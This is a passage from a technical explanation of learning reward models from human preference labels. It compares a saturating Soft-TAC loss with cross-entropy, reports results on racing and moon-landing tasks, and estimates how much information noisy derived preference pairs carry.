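y · tanh(α(G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)))

where the constant α sets how quickly the function levels off. This limits the influence of pairs that strongly contradict the model. Suppose the model predicts a lead of 4 for the trajectory that the label marks as worse. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the pair pushes the lead down with a force of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. With Soft-TAC and an α of 1, the force is about 0.001. A false pair that spread from one careless answer would therefore do little damage to an otherwise good model. But a correct label that contradicts a bad model would have just as little effect.

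In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, average lap times were 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with cross-entropy. The labels came from recorded lap times, so they contained no human error, but the simple reward model couldn't fit all of them. In the moon-landing task, which used human labels, the success rate was 70 per cent with Soft-TAC and 50 per cent with cross-entropy, a difference that could be due to chance.

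Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large α, label noise doesn't change the best reward function if every pair is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly and some reward function fits all the correct labels. Pairs derived from a preference between sets can break the first condition. When a person prefers set A to set B, copying that label to all nine pairs mislabels the same four every time, so collecting more labels this way doesn't correct them.

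### When many derived pairs are worth less than one label

Binary entropy shows how quickly errors reduce the value of a pair. If a stated preference is right with probability q, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, it provides

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information about the person's true preference. A label that is always right provides 1 bit, and a coin flip provides none.

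| Probability that the pair is right | Information in bits | Pairs needed to match one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 34 |
| 55.6% (5 of 9) | 0.0089 | 112 |

The nine pairs copied from "A is better than B" therefore provide 0.08 bits in total by this measure. A direct label from someone who is right 88 per cent of the time provides 0.47 bits, almost six times as much.

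Adding up the bits in this way assumes that the pairs are about separate questions and that their errors are independent, which isn't true of pairs derived from the same labels. Suppose one group label produces 64 pairs, each right 90 per cent of the time. The sum would be 34 bits, but the person chose between two answers, which conveys at most 1 bit. Any further information comes from the assumption used to derive the pairs, such as transitivity or the uniformity of a group.

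The same measure can help decide whether more careful labelling is worth the time. With the error rates implied by the FARPLS study, the plain interface yields about 2.4 bits per minute and the slower FARPLS interface about 2.5, so they are about equally efficient for separate pairs. Accuracy matters more for a sorted list, because errors spread to other pairs. The chance that all four answers in an insertion are right is 60 per cent with the plain interface and 79 per cent with FARPLS.

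A program can also take the reliability of derived pairs into account during training. The cross-entropy loss accepts any label y between 0 and 1, so if held-out answers suggest that a certain kind of derived pair is right 80 per cent of the time, the program can use 0.8 instead of 1. This keeps the model from becoming too certain of any one pair, because the loss is then lowest at a predicted lead of about 1.4, whereas with a label of 1 it keeps falling as the lead grows. The program also has to give derived pairs less weight to allow for the dependence between them.
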